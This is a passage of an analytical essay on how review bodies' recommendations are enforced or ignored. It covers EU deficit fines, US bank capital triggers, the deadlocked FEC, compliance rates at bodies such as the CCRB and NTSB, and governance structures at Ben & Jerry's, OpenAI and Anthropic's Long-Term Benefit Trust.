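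The shift also gave the Commission a reason to become more cautious. Under the old rule, it could recommend severe measures knowing that ministers would take the blame for approving or rejecting them. Under the new one, proposing a fine was nearly the same as imposing it. Greater caution could therefore cancel out the whole benefit of the reform. In a hypothetical case, if the Commission had previously recommended 80% of the fines that the rules called for and ministers had approved a quarter of those, 20% would have taken effect. If ministers now blocked only 5% of proposals but the Commission proposed only 20% of the required fines, 19% would take effect.

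Two decisions in one summer cannot establish that this happened. The Commission may have thought that fining governments with large deficits would only enlarge the deficits. The timing was also unusual, because Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier and Spain was struggling to form a government after two elections. The procedure may still have some influence without fines, since both countries received new deadlines and had to keep negotiating with the Commission over their budgets. But no country had paid a fine by then (auf dem Brinke 2016, *The excessive deficit procedure has never led to a fine*), so governments had little reason to fear one. Any improvement in budgets after 2011 would also be hard to credit to the new voting rule, because the debt crisis had made borrowing expensive for the governments with the weakest finances.

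### Triggers for bank supervisors

Legislators can also try to remove the second actor's choice. American bank supervisors examine banks and decide what to do about the weaknesses they find. Many banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s, and deposit insurance funds had to cover the losses. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examined how supervisors had dealt with troubled banks. According to its report *Bank Supervision*, supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of 72 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used their strongest powers, although those banks may have differed from the others.

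In 1991 Congress responded with a system called prompt corrective action, which requires supervisors to impose tighter restrictions as a bank's capital falls relative to its assets. Capital is roughly the value of a bank's assets minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. At the first level of undercapitalisation, the bank must limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. If tangible equity, the most solid form of capital, falls to 2% of assets or less, supervisors generally have 90 days to close the bank or take control of it.

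The GAO had instead recommended triggers based on specific unsafe practices, because supervisors had been addressing falling capital without addressing its causes. GAO's *Deposit Insurance* explains that Congress required standards for matters other than capital in a separate section of the law. The mandatory steps, however, depended on capital, which is easier to express as a number.

The financial crisis that began in 2007 tested the triggers on a large scale. By June 2011, more than 300 insured institutions had failed, costing the insurance fund an estimated total of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). Supervisors had mostly done what the law required. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's internal watchdog, concluded that they had applied the system appropriately, but that the system's reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had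 limited its effect.

The delay comes from how banks measure capital. In an invented example, a bank has assets of $100 million and owes its depositors $90 million, leaving capital of $10 million. Its loans will eventually lose $12 million, so it is already insolvent by $2 million. But it has recorded only $3 million of those losses so far, so its accounts show capital of $7 million on assets of $97 million, a ratio of 7.2%. A trigger set at 5% would not yet require anyone to act.

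The GAO found that problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before its capital falls, and that a bank below the capital standards may be beyond rescue whatever supervisors do. Failed banks that had gone through prompt corrective action cost the insurance fund about as much as those that had not, according to American Banker's *GAO: Regulators' Response System Needs to be Fixed*. That comparison leaves out any banks that raised new capital after reaching a trigger and survived, so it cannot show how many failures the system prevented. Banks that failed without reaching a trigger may also have collapsed for different reasons.

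A capital trigger leaves discretion at an earlier step, when managers and examiners judge how much a doubtful loan is still worth. A manager who postpones recording a loss also postpones the supervisor's duty to act. Even accurate accounts can leave out a danger. Silicon Valley Bank was in the highest capital category at the end of 2022, but that category did not reflect the full fall in its bonds' value. The bank collapsed the following March when depositors withdrew their money.

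The American Banker opinion article *Clock's Running Out to Fix Prompt Corrective Action* argues that simpler measures could detect trouble sooner, and notes that some banks failed just as supervisors were publishing the orders against them. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators, resisted the GAO's findings and wanted time to judge the reforms that followed the crisis. An earlier trigger would also force supervisors to restrict more banks that would have recovered without help.

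The effect of the 1991 law's mandatory steps before the crisis is hard to measure because other things changed at about the same time. The law also required regulators to resolve failed banks in the way that cost the insurance fund least, and the economy recovered from a recession soon afterwards. Few banks came near the thresholds during this quiet period, so it provides little evidence about whether the mandatory steps prevented failures.

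### Lawsuits when the election commission does not act

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces the laws on political fundraising and spending in the United States. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. The commission needs four votes to open an investigation, impose a penalty or issue formal advice. This rule prevents either party from using the agency against the other, but it also lets three commissioners block any case. Such deadlocks became much more common after 2008.

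In the 1970s, Congress gave people who file complaints with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) a limited power to enforce campaign finance law themselves. If the FEC dismisses a complaint or takes no action on it for 120 days, the complainant may ask a federal court to declare the dismissal or delay contrary to law. If the court agrees, the FEC has 30 days to comply. If the FEC does not comply, the complainant may sue the alleged offender directly.

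Federal judges made the first of these steps harder. When commissioners deadlock and close a case, courts look at the reasons given by those who voted against pursuing it. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2018, and again in 2021, that judges could not review a dismissal based on prosecutorial discretion, an agency's freedom to decide which cases deserve its resources. A judge dissented each time. Under these rulings, three commissioners could block a case and prevent judges from reviewing that decision by citing prosecutorial discretion.

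By 2021, Democratic commissioners on the Federal Election Commission (FEC) were deliberately keeping cases open after deadlocked votes. They refused to supply the fourth vote needed to close a case, so the public record showed no decision. When the complainant sued over the delay, they also refused to let the agency's lawyers defend the suit. The complainant could then win by default, wait 30 days and sue the alleged offender. A deadlock could therefore lead to a private lawsuit instead of a dismissal, although the statute had not changed. Republican commissioners objected that judges were issuing orders without knowing that the FEC had already voted.

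The appeals court limited the tactic in 2024, in a case about a political group called 45Committee. It held that the FEC had complied with a court's order to act by voting on whether to pursue the complaint, even though the vote failed, so the complainant could not take over the case. A second enforcer whose right to sue depends on the agency's failure to act can therefore face disputes over what counts as acting.

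The FEC then lost the ability to vote at all. One Republican commissioner left in January 2025 to work for the vice president, President Trump removed a Democratic commissioner weeks later, and another Republican had resigned by the end of April. That left three members, one short of the four the law requires for a quorum, and a third Republican left in October. The commission had lost its quorum for the third time in a decade, according to WBHM's *The Federal Election Commission is down to 2 members*. The previous gap ended in December 2020, when the Senate confirmed three commissioners, according to Garrett's *Federal Election Commission* (2023).

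In the 12 months before May 2025, the FEC closed 180 cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. By October 2026, it had closed no more cases and imposed no new penalties, and its backlog had grown in a year from 154 cases to 307, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026). When two members of Congress asked the agency in July 2026 for help against false election information from AI chatbots, a commissioner replied that it "cannot proceed". Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer whose organisation brings complaints, told CBS News that campaigns were testing the limits more than before. The stoppage coincided with record political spending, so complaints might have increased even with a full commission.

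Complainants can still go to court, but in April 2026 the FEC (2026) notified a federal court that, without a quorum, it had no authority to argue the merits of a complainant's lawsuit. It filed a similar notice in a second lawsuit later that month. The statute's wording might now make it easier for complainants to sue alleged offenders themselves, because a commission that cannot vote cannot claim that a failed vote counts as compliance. But a judge could also decide that a delay is lawful when the agency cannot act. Either way, private plaintiffs have to pay for their own lawyers and investigations, and they are likely to sue opponents they already dislike.

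Many of the cases may expire before the FEC decides them. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* that nearly a third of the backlog is approaching the five-year limit for bringing a case. As with the Appellate Body, those who control appointments can stop enforcement without changing the enforcement rules. The president waited until February 2026 to nominate two Republicans, and a Senate committee approved them only on 1 December, on a party-line vote.

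If the full Senate confirms both nominees, the FEC will have exactly four members, two from each party. The commission generally needs four affirmative votes to carry out its core functions, according to Perkins Coie's *Federal Election Commission Poised to Regain Quorum* (2026), so any one commissioner will be able to block a case.

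## How often recommendations are followed

Trade panels and election commissioners decide fairly few cases. Some other reviewers make hundreds of recommendations a year, enough to calculate how often the executor follows them. New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) investigates complaints against police officers and recommends discipline, but the police commissioner decides. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and sends safety recommendations to regulators and companies. The GAO audits federal agencies and recommends fixes. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Data monitoring committees advise the company or agency responsible for a clinical trial (the sponsor) on whether to stop the trial.

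The table draws on CCRB's *Annual Report 2025*, GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, an older count in AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues*, and a figure that Meta's board gave in 2025.

| Reviewer | Rate | Recommendations counted | What counts as followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCRB | 84% | Discipline cases decided in 2025, except where the officer had left or the police had already ruled | The same discipline or harsher |
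| GAO | 77% | Those made in fiscal year 2020 | Fully implemented by September 2025 |
| NTSB | Almost 82% | More than 12,100 since 1967 (older figure) | Recorded by the NTSB as a success |
| Meta's Oversight Board | About 75% | More than 300 policy recommendations since 2021 | Implemented or in progress |
| Data monitoring committees | No official rate | | |

### Police discipline in New York

New York City police followed 30% of the CCRB's disciplinary recommendations in 2024, a record low, and 84% a year later, although the board had gained no new powers. The rate rose mainly because the police department changed how it handled a deadline. State law generally gives the department 18 months from an incident to begin disciplinary proceedings. From February 2023 to February 2025, the department generally refused to review recommendations that arrived with fewer than 60 days left, according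 to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit on the Timeliness of Civilian Complaint Review Board's Investigations*. It closed those cases without discipline. Commissioner Jessica Tisch ended the policy in March 2025.

The auditors examined 1,929 recommendations for milder discipline, such as retraining or lost vacation days, from January 2024 to May 2025. The police imposed at least the recommended discipline in 889 cases, or 46%. They closed 993 without review, imposed no discipline in 33 and imposed less than the board wanted in 14. The department asked the auditors to leave out the 993 unreviewed cases, which would have raised the rate to 95%. That rate measures how often the police agreed with the board in the cases they reviewed.

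The audit's counts also allow both rates to be worked out for each commissioner.

| Commissioner | Followed, all cases | Cases the police reviewed | Followed, reviewed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Caban | 23% of 721 | 183 | 90% |
| Thomas Donlon (acting) | 6% of 302 | 19 | 100% |
| Jessica Tisch, to May 2025 | 78% of 906 | 734 | 96% |

All three departments nearly always agreed with the board on the cases they reviewed, but they differed in how many they reviewed. Under the ordinary default, a department could reject a finding by leaving it unread until the deadline passed.

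The CCRB was partly to blame. Of the complaints it upheld, 62% took more than 480 days to close. Finished investigations waited five months on average for a panel of board members to vote, and unfilled seats on the board slowed the voting. But lateness does not explain the low rate by itself, because the police could evidently deal with late cases when their commissioner wanted them to. In 2025 the CCRB upheld allegations against 1,757 officers, 1,109 of them in complaints it closed within 60 days of the deadline, and its rate still rose sharply.

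### Audits, accidents and posts

The share of GAO recommendations that were implemented rose from 70% in 2024 to 77% in 2025, but part of the rise comes from a change in measurement. The GAO used to check recommendations after four years and now checks them after five, because agencies need longer to solve problems that involve several of them. Judging by its historical data, the extra year adds about four percentage points, which leaves about three points to be explained by something else. The rate counts only recommendations that were fully implemented.

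The rate differs when it is measured over a different period. GAO (2026) also reports that agencies have implemented about 84% of the more than 4,000 cybersecurity recommendations it has made since 2010. Agencies have had up to 15 years to carry out the oldest. By contrast, GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reports that the Treasury implemented 4 of 34 priority recommendations in about a year. GAO selects these as the most important of the recommendations that agencies have not yet carried out, so a low rate is to be expected.

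The NTSB issued 131 new recommendations in 2025, 14 of them urgent, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Their success rate will not be known for some time, because the board usually monitors a recommendation for several years before closing it, as its *Safety Recommendations* explains. The success rate can depend heavily on whether open recommendations are counted. If recipients have carried out 60 of 100 recommendations and refused 15, and the other 25 are still open, the rate is 80% when only closed recommendations are counted and 60% when all are.

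The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, is the most frequent recipient of NTSB recommendations. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of those it received over 25 years were either closed by the NTSB because the response was unacceptable or replaced with new ones after another crash.

Meta's Oversight Board makes binding rulings on individual posts, which Meta has promised to carry out unless doing so would break the law. The board's policy recommendations are only advice. In 2023 it used both powers in a case about a video in which Hun Sen, then Cambodia's prime minister, threatened opponents with violence. Meta removed the video as the board ordered but declined its recommendation to suspend his accounts for at least six months. The rate in the table covers only policy recommendations, and it counts work in progress that Meta might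 never finish.

### Committees that can advise stopping a clinical trial

In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the new treatment. The sponsor normally avoids looking at the results, since knowing them could influence how it runs the trial. A data monitoring committee therefore reviews the results as they accumulate, so that someone can notice if the treatment is killing people. It can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop.

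The sponsor usually appoints the committee, much as plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors, and often pays its members. Members typically include doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and sometimes an ethicist. They are supposed to have no significant financial stake in the result and no other role in the trial. Most earn their living at universities or hospitals, so they have less to lose by displeasing a sponsor than an auditor who depends on clients' fees.

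Before seeing any results, the sponsor and the committee normally agree on stopping rules, which set out how strong the evidence must be to end the trial early. Without such rules, frequent checking would produce false alarms. Suppose a treatment has no effect and the committee checks the results five times, using the usual 5% significance test each time. The chance that at least one check wrongly shows an effect is about 14%.

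The O'Brien–Fleming rule, a common solution, demands much stronger evidence early in the trial. At check k of K equally spaced checks, the result justifies stopping if

|z| ≥ c × √(K ÷ k)

where z is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance. For five checks, c is about 2.04, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. The threshold is 4.56 at the first check, 3.23 at the second, 2.28 at the fourth and 2.04 at the last.

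In an invented trial with two groups of equal size, 60 patients on a placebo and 35 on the drug have died by the second check, so z is roughly 25 ÷ √95, or 2.6. That is above the 1.96 needed to count the drug as effective in an ordinary test, but under the rule the committee should wait. If the deaths reach 110 and 70 by the fourth check, z is about 3.0, and the committee may recommend stopping the trial so that everyone can have the drug.

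Trial plans often set a lower threshold for stopping for harm than for benefit, because protecting patients from a treatment requires less proof than recommending it. They may also let a committee recommend stopping for futility, when a trial has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end.

The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, tested combined hormone therapy on 16,608 women after menopause. Its plan included a threshold for breast cancer and an index that weighed the main harms against the main benefits. In May 2002 the breast cancer results crossed the threshold and the index indicated more harm than benefit. The trial's oversight committee recommended stopping, and the federal health institute that sponsored the trial ended the treatment in July, about three years early.

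Stopping rules resemble the capital triggers for American banks, but they guide the committee that reviews the trial rather than the sponsor that can stop it. Even when a rule is met, the committee may decide that the trial should continue, and the sponsor may reject the committee's advice.

The committee sends its recommendation to the sponsor or to a steering group that runs the trial. If the committee recommends continuing, it usually says little else, so that nobody can guess the results. If it recommends stopping, it may show the data to a few senior people, who then decide whether to stop the trial.

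Sponsors have strong reasons to accept a warning of harm. They cannot easily dispute it, because the committee has seen data that they have not. If they continued the trial and more patients died, the ignored warning could be used against them in court. Even if a sponsor ignores the warning, the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines in the United States, can suspend the trial, and a hospital's ethics committee can withdraw its approval for patients there. Sponsors therefore probably follow most warnings of harm, but no official count exists, so nobody can give a reliable figure.

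Argos Therapeutics, a small American company, did not follow its committee's February 2017 recommendation to stop a trial for futility. The trial was testing rocapuldencel-T, an immunotherapy made from each patient's own cells, in 462 people with advanced kidney cancer. Argos reviewed the interim data itself, consulted the FDA and continued, arguing that the benefits of an immunotherapy might take longer to appear. No benefit appeared, and Argos ended the trial in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy that year. Median survival was about 28 months with the treatment and 32 months without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

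Argos would have lost its main product by stopping, so it had much to gain from even a small chance that the committee was wrong. Refusal was also easier to defend because the committee had warned that the treatment was unlikely to work, not that it was dangerous. The case became public because Argos had to inform its shareholders. A private company might have continued without outsiders learning of the advice.

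### Duties to reply

Trial sponsors have no general duty to publish a committee's recommendation or their reasons for rejecting it. Executors in the other four systems have to answer in some form. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to tell the NTSB in writing whether the department will adopt a recommendation, and must explain any refusal. Federal agency heads have 180 days to tell Congress what they have done about the GAO's recommendations. Meta has promised to answer its board's policy recommendations publicly within 60 days. New York's police commissioner must explain in writing any departure from the CCRB's recommendation within 45 days of imposing discipline.

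Even when recipients must reply to a recommendation, it has no effect unless they act on it. But the duty makes a failure to reply a visible breach, and it gives outsiders reasons to examine. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, Congress also receives a yearly list of recommendations to the Secretary of Transportation and the Coast Guard that the NTSB closed as unacceptable, with any explanations from both sides. Legislators can then ask about particular refusals instead of the average rate at which recommendations are followed.

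New York's experience suggests that requiring the police to explain their decisions achieves little alone. A 2019 change to the city's charter required the commissioner to explain every reduction in discipline, where previously only the most serious cases had needed a letter. Five years later, the rate at which the Civilian Complaint Review Board's recommendations were followed reached a record low. The police could give the same reason, a lack of time, for hundreds of cases. The New York City Comptroller also found that they had neglected the duty, failing to report the outcome of 289 of 2,000 recommendations. They supplied many of these outcomes after the auditors asked, but 93 were still missing in August 2025.

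Comparing the five systems cannot show how much a duty to reply helps, because they also differ in the consequences of refusing a recommendation. Trial sponsors have the weakest public duty to reply but risk lawsuits and regulatory action if they ignore a warning of harm. Police commissioners must explain themselves but risk much less by refusing. A duty to reply probably helps most when somebody reads the replies and can penalise a bad one.

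### Why a high rate can mislead

A reviewer can raise its compliance rate, the share of its recommendations that are followed, by making easier recommendations. Suppose executors follow 95% of easy recommendations and 20% of hard ones. A reviewer that makes 90 easy recommendations and 10 hard ones has a rate of 87.5%. If it makes 70 easy ones and 30 hard ones, the rate falls to 72.5%, although executors now carry out six hard recommendations instead of two. Judging the reviewer by its rate therefore penalises it for making harder recommendations.

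Reviewers may also ask for what they expect to get, as the models of courts predict. Since 2021 the CCRB has based its recommendations on the police department's own penalty guidelines, expecting that this would reduce disagreement with the commissioner. It departed from the guidelines in only 9 cases in 2025. Shared guidelines can make discipline fairer, but a commissioner who follows a recommendation based on them may be doing only what the department already considered right.

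The rate also leaves out cases that never produced a recommendation. Because it lacked the money, the CCRB closed 1,479 of the 5,575 complaints it received in fiscal year 2025 without investigating them. Some of those complaints might have led to findings that the police would have resisted.

An accepted recommendation may not lead to the recommended discipline. In the most serious cases, where the CCRB wanted formal charges, the auditors counted 541 of 627 recommendations (86%) as accepted because the police had served charges. Of those 541 cases, 461 had no outcome yet and 64 had ended in plea deals, 59 of which produced a milder category of discipline than the board had recommended. The acceptance rate is therefore very weak evidence of how the department punishes serious misconduct.

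When an agency makes a recommended repair that it was already planning, the repair can still count as a success for the GAO. To measure the GAO's influence, researchers would need to know what the agency would have done without the recommendation, and compliance rates don't show that.

The greatest danger is that the few recommendations refused are the ones that matter most. Suppose 95 of 100 recommendations would each prevent one unit of harm and the other five would each prevent 50. An executor who follows the 95 and refuses the five has a compliance rate of 95% but prevents only about 28% of the preventable harm.

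In 2025, while the CCRB's overall rate was recovering, Tisch rejected a police trial judge's recommendation to dismiss Lieutenant Jonathan Rivera, whose actions during a traffic stop had led to the death of Allan Feliz. According to Hoodline (2025), Tisch argued that Rivera had made a split-second decision. She may have been right, but a rate that counts every case equally gives her refusal to dismiss him no more weight than a refusal to order retraining.

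The NTSB's recommendations have been only partly followed since the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport that killed 67 people in January 2025. The Secretary of Transportation acted immediately on the urgent recommendations it issued that March. The board's final report in early 2026 made 50 recommendations, and six months later the NTSB said that many serious safety gaps remained. One recommendation was to require equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. In simulations, this equipment could have alerted the pilots 59 seconds before the collision, according to AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. The House and Senate had each produced a bill in response, but they left for their August recess without agreeing on a final version.

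## Company boards and trusts with power over management

Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave a small group of people the power to make binding decisions. Ben & Jerry's independent directors could overrule the company's owner on the brand's social mission. OpenAI's nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors. But each company also needed money from an owner or investors, or work from employees, and the people who supplied these had ways to undo a lawful decision they disliked.

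### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed, unusually, that Ben & Jerry's would keep a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The merger agreement made these directors responsible for the social mission and brand integrity, and Unilever responsible for finances and operations. It was less clear who should prevail when a decision affected both areas.

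Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, writes that Unilever and the independent board of Ben & Jerry's kept their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel, because it did not want the ice cream sold in the occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever objected. Opponents of the decision organised boycotts, and several American states sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion.

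In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee a permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever argued that it could make this decision itself because it was financial and operational. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued, but a federal judge declined to block the deal while the case continued, because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled in December, and the deal stood.

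The independent directors' approval right rested on a contract. Because Unilever owned the subsidiary, it could sign the deal first and leave the directors to persuade a court. *Social Mission Impossible* (2024), a law review article, traces this weakness to the two-tier structure of parent and subsidiary. A separate board helped Ben & Jerry's pursue its mission, but the company's single shareholder had different aims and faced few constraints. Investors who had supported the mission no longer held shares in Ben & Jerry's itself. The article argues that a parent should owe such a subsidiary duties like those of a fiduciary, who must put someone else's interests first.

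Unilever controlled who ran its subsidiary Ben & Jerry's. It dismissed the chief executive, David Stever, and Ben & Jerry's accused it of firing him for supporting the brand's political activism. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder, quit during the dispute. In late 2025 Unilever split its ice cream brands into a separate company, so Ben & Jerry's independent directors could no longer put pressure on Unilever.

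Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, base an argument about AI companies on this case in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026). They call people like the independent directors "self-appointed mission guardians" and say the directors did double damage, because Unilever's investors lost money and the Israeli licensee ended up with a permanent right to do what the directors had tried to stop.

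Both parts of that verdict need some qualification. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the announcement, as Gioino reports, but the boycotts were not the only cause. Unilever warned investors about rising costs in the same week, and within six months it had made an unpopular and unsuccessful bid for GSK's consumer health business. As for the mission, Unilever would presumably have kept renewing the licence if the independent board had never existed. The directors' decision therefore made a renewable licence permanent, which is a smaller loss than the whole Israeli business. The verdict also leaves out whatever the directors achieved during twenty years of private disagreement.

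### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit subsidiary that employed the staff and took the investors' money. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It had clear legal authority to do so. But nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and the board reversed its decision within days. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat believable. An employee who expected most colleagues to leave also had little reason to stay, whatever they thought of the dismissal.

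Testimony in a 2026 trial adds detail about what the directors could see and how they lost support. The trial arose from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, against the company for becoming a for-profit business. The witnesses included Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023 and briefly replaced Altman as chief executive.

Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board that reviewed models before release. She answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). Her account is disputed. She gave it under oath, but it concerns a conversation between two people, and she now leads a rival company. The jury's verdict against Musk on 18 May does not settle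 the matter, because the lawsuit was about OpenAI's change of structure. If she is right, a manager tried to take a model past a reviewer by telling a colleague that no review was necessary. An approval right offers little protection against this unless staff check such claims with the reviewer.

The nonprofit board also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT's 2022 release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for another of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness. Other former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports.

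Murati's position in November 2023 helps explain why the dismissal failed. She testified that Altman was at times deceptive and set executives against one another. Even so, she wanted him to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She said OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She already believed much of the complaint against Altman, but acting on it looked enormously damaging. Most employees had far less reason to believe the complaint, because the board had given them almost no evidence for its conclusion.

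Altman returned, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. Some prominent safety researchers later founded competing companies. Fried told Gioino that the directors, by trying to make OpenAI safer, seem to have made it less safe overall. The claim is stronger here than for Ben & Jerry's, because the directors would have kept their seats if they had done nothing. But Fried overstates it when he says every director who cared about safety has gone, since Adam D'Angelo, who had voted for the dismissal, stayed on the new board. It is also unclear how many of the later departures resulted from the failed dismissal rather than from the conduct that had prompted it.

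### How Anthropic's trust works

When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it gave an economic reason. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, so directors tend to put stockholders' financial interests first. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with the company, but people harmed by an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on outsiders, usually cannot. Anthropic expected AI to create very large externalities, including threats to national security and to humanity, before laws caught up. Because it was a public benefit corporation, its directors could already consider such harms, but the people who might suffer them could not hold the directors to account. The trust was meant to act as a stockholder that votes for directors but has no financial interest in the company.

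Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. A special class of shares, Class T, lets them elect directors and remove the ones they have elected. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as the company's outside counsel, describe the plan in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees would elect one of five directors at first, then two and then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. By October 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust was entitled to fill four.

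Anthropic's trust has chosen at least four directors. In January, when two of the original trustees stepped down, Anthropic (2026) identified Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, as trust appointees. loops lists Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan as the trust's directors in October, after Kreps had left. According to The Standard, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Liddell, a former White House official, and Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. These appointments show that the trustees use their power, but nothing public suggests that management opposed any of them. thezvi thinks the trust is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

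The trustees depend on Anthropic for much of what they know. They may request any information reasonably suited to their purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The company must also give them advance notice of certain major actions. They can then object or reconsider whom they elect, but the notice requirement gives them no veto.

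Somebody must also be able to act if the trustees neglect their duties. In an ordinary family trust, the beneficiaries can go to court. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows, and has a stated purpose but no beneficiaries. According to Morley and colleagues, the company that the trust oversees may enforce that purpose in court, and so may groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Members of the public cannot sue. If it were a charitable trust, a state attorney general could normally enforce it.

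The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the trust or its powers:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree to a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree to one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic said it included the supermajority provision as a "failsafe" because the trust was an experiment and few people design a new institution correctly at the first attempt. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not disclose the percentages.

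loops found no provision in the October version of Anthropic's public charter that lets other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one requires the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. The stockholders' power must therefore come from the unpublished trust agreement. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reached a similar conclusion about an earlier charter and suggested that the right to enforce the trust might matter most.

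### Who can outvote whom after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes five classes of stock with very different voting rights.

| Class | Main holders | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share on general matters |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them |
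| F | A company that belongs to seven co-founders | 50.1% of the votes on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |

The founders' votes also elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. Any four of the seven founders can normally decide how to cast the Class F vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, but Libnanews' *Anthropic* notes that some decisions need more. Issuing new shares does not dilute the 50.1%. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share without payment. The trust could still appoint its directors after that, and holders of Class A shares would decide the rest.

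These rules affect who could overrule the trustees. In the trust's early years, outsiders worried that a few large investors, such as Amazon and Google, might be able to. According to thezvi, both now receive Class N shares, which carry no general vote. Public investors also have less voting power than their investment suggests. If a change to the trust went to an ordinary vote and needed, say, 75%, they could not pass it alone with their 49.9%. The founders, with 50.1%, would need about half of the public investors' votes (24.9 ÷ 49.9).

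If thezvi is right that founders and employees can together overrule the trust, some of that power belongs to the managers whom the trust's directors supervise. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the president, are two of the seven founders. Employees might restrain them, because the Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity, and an employee who has given away most of their stake has less to gain from a hurried release. But employees may trust their managers more than they trust five outsiders, as most of OpenAI's staff apparently did in 2023.

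If someone who does not share Anthropic's mission acquired the Class T share from its present trustees, the directors would still have to follow the rules on the company's public benefit purpose, according to The Standard. But the board could decide that a profitable product benefits the public, so this duty is a weak substitute for trustees who want to ask difficult questions.

### Whether investors should be able to remove the guardians

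Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's arrangement is better than OpenAI's earlier one, mainly because of the stockholders' failsafe, which Gioino calls a kill switch. Guardians whom nobody can remove may impose very large losses on investors, who then look for a way around them. In both earlier cases, the guardians ended up with less than they started with. Fried told Gioino that guardians who know investors can dismiss them will stop before causing such losses.

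Fried also points out that the trust has narrower powers. It chooses most but not all of the directors, and some decisions need a supermajority of the board. Since October 2025, OpenAI's foundation has appointed every director, and Fried doubts that the foundation's directors face more restraint than the board did in 2023. He doesn't expect the present directors to act rashly, but he thinks a structure has to work for decades, with successors who may be less agreeable. He sees a drawback even in Anthropic's version, because managers who also need the trust's support will decide more slowly.

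Zach Stein-Perlman draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same provision. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on his website AI Lab Watch, he argues that nobody outside the company can judge the failsafe without knowing the required percentages. If a few investors could easily reach those percentages, the trustees would lose their powers as soon as they did anything investors disliked. The threat of a vote might be enough to keep the trustees quiet. He also suspects that Anthropic would have published the terms if they had made the trust look strong. He objects to the secrecy, but he does not want trustees with unlimited power and accepts that some other group should perhaps be able to intervene.

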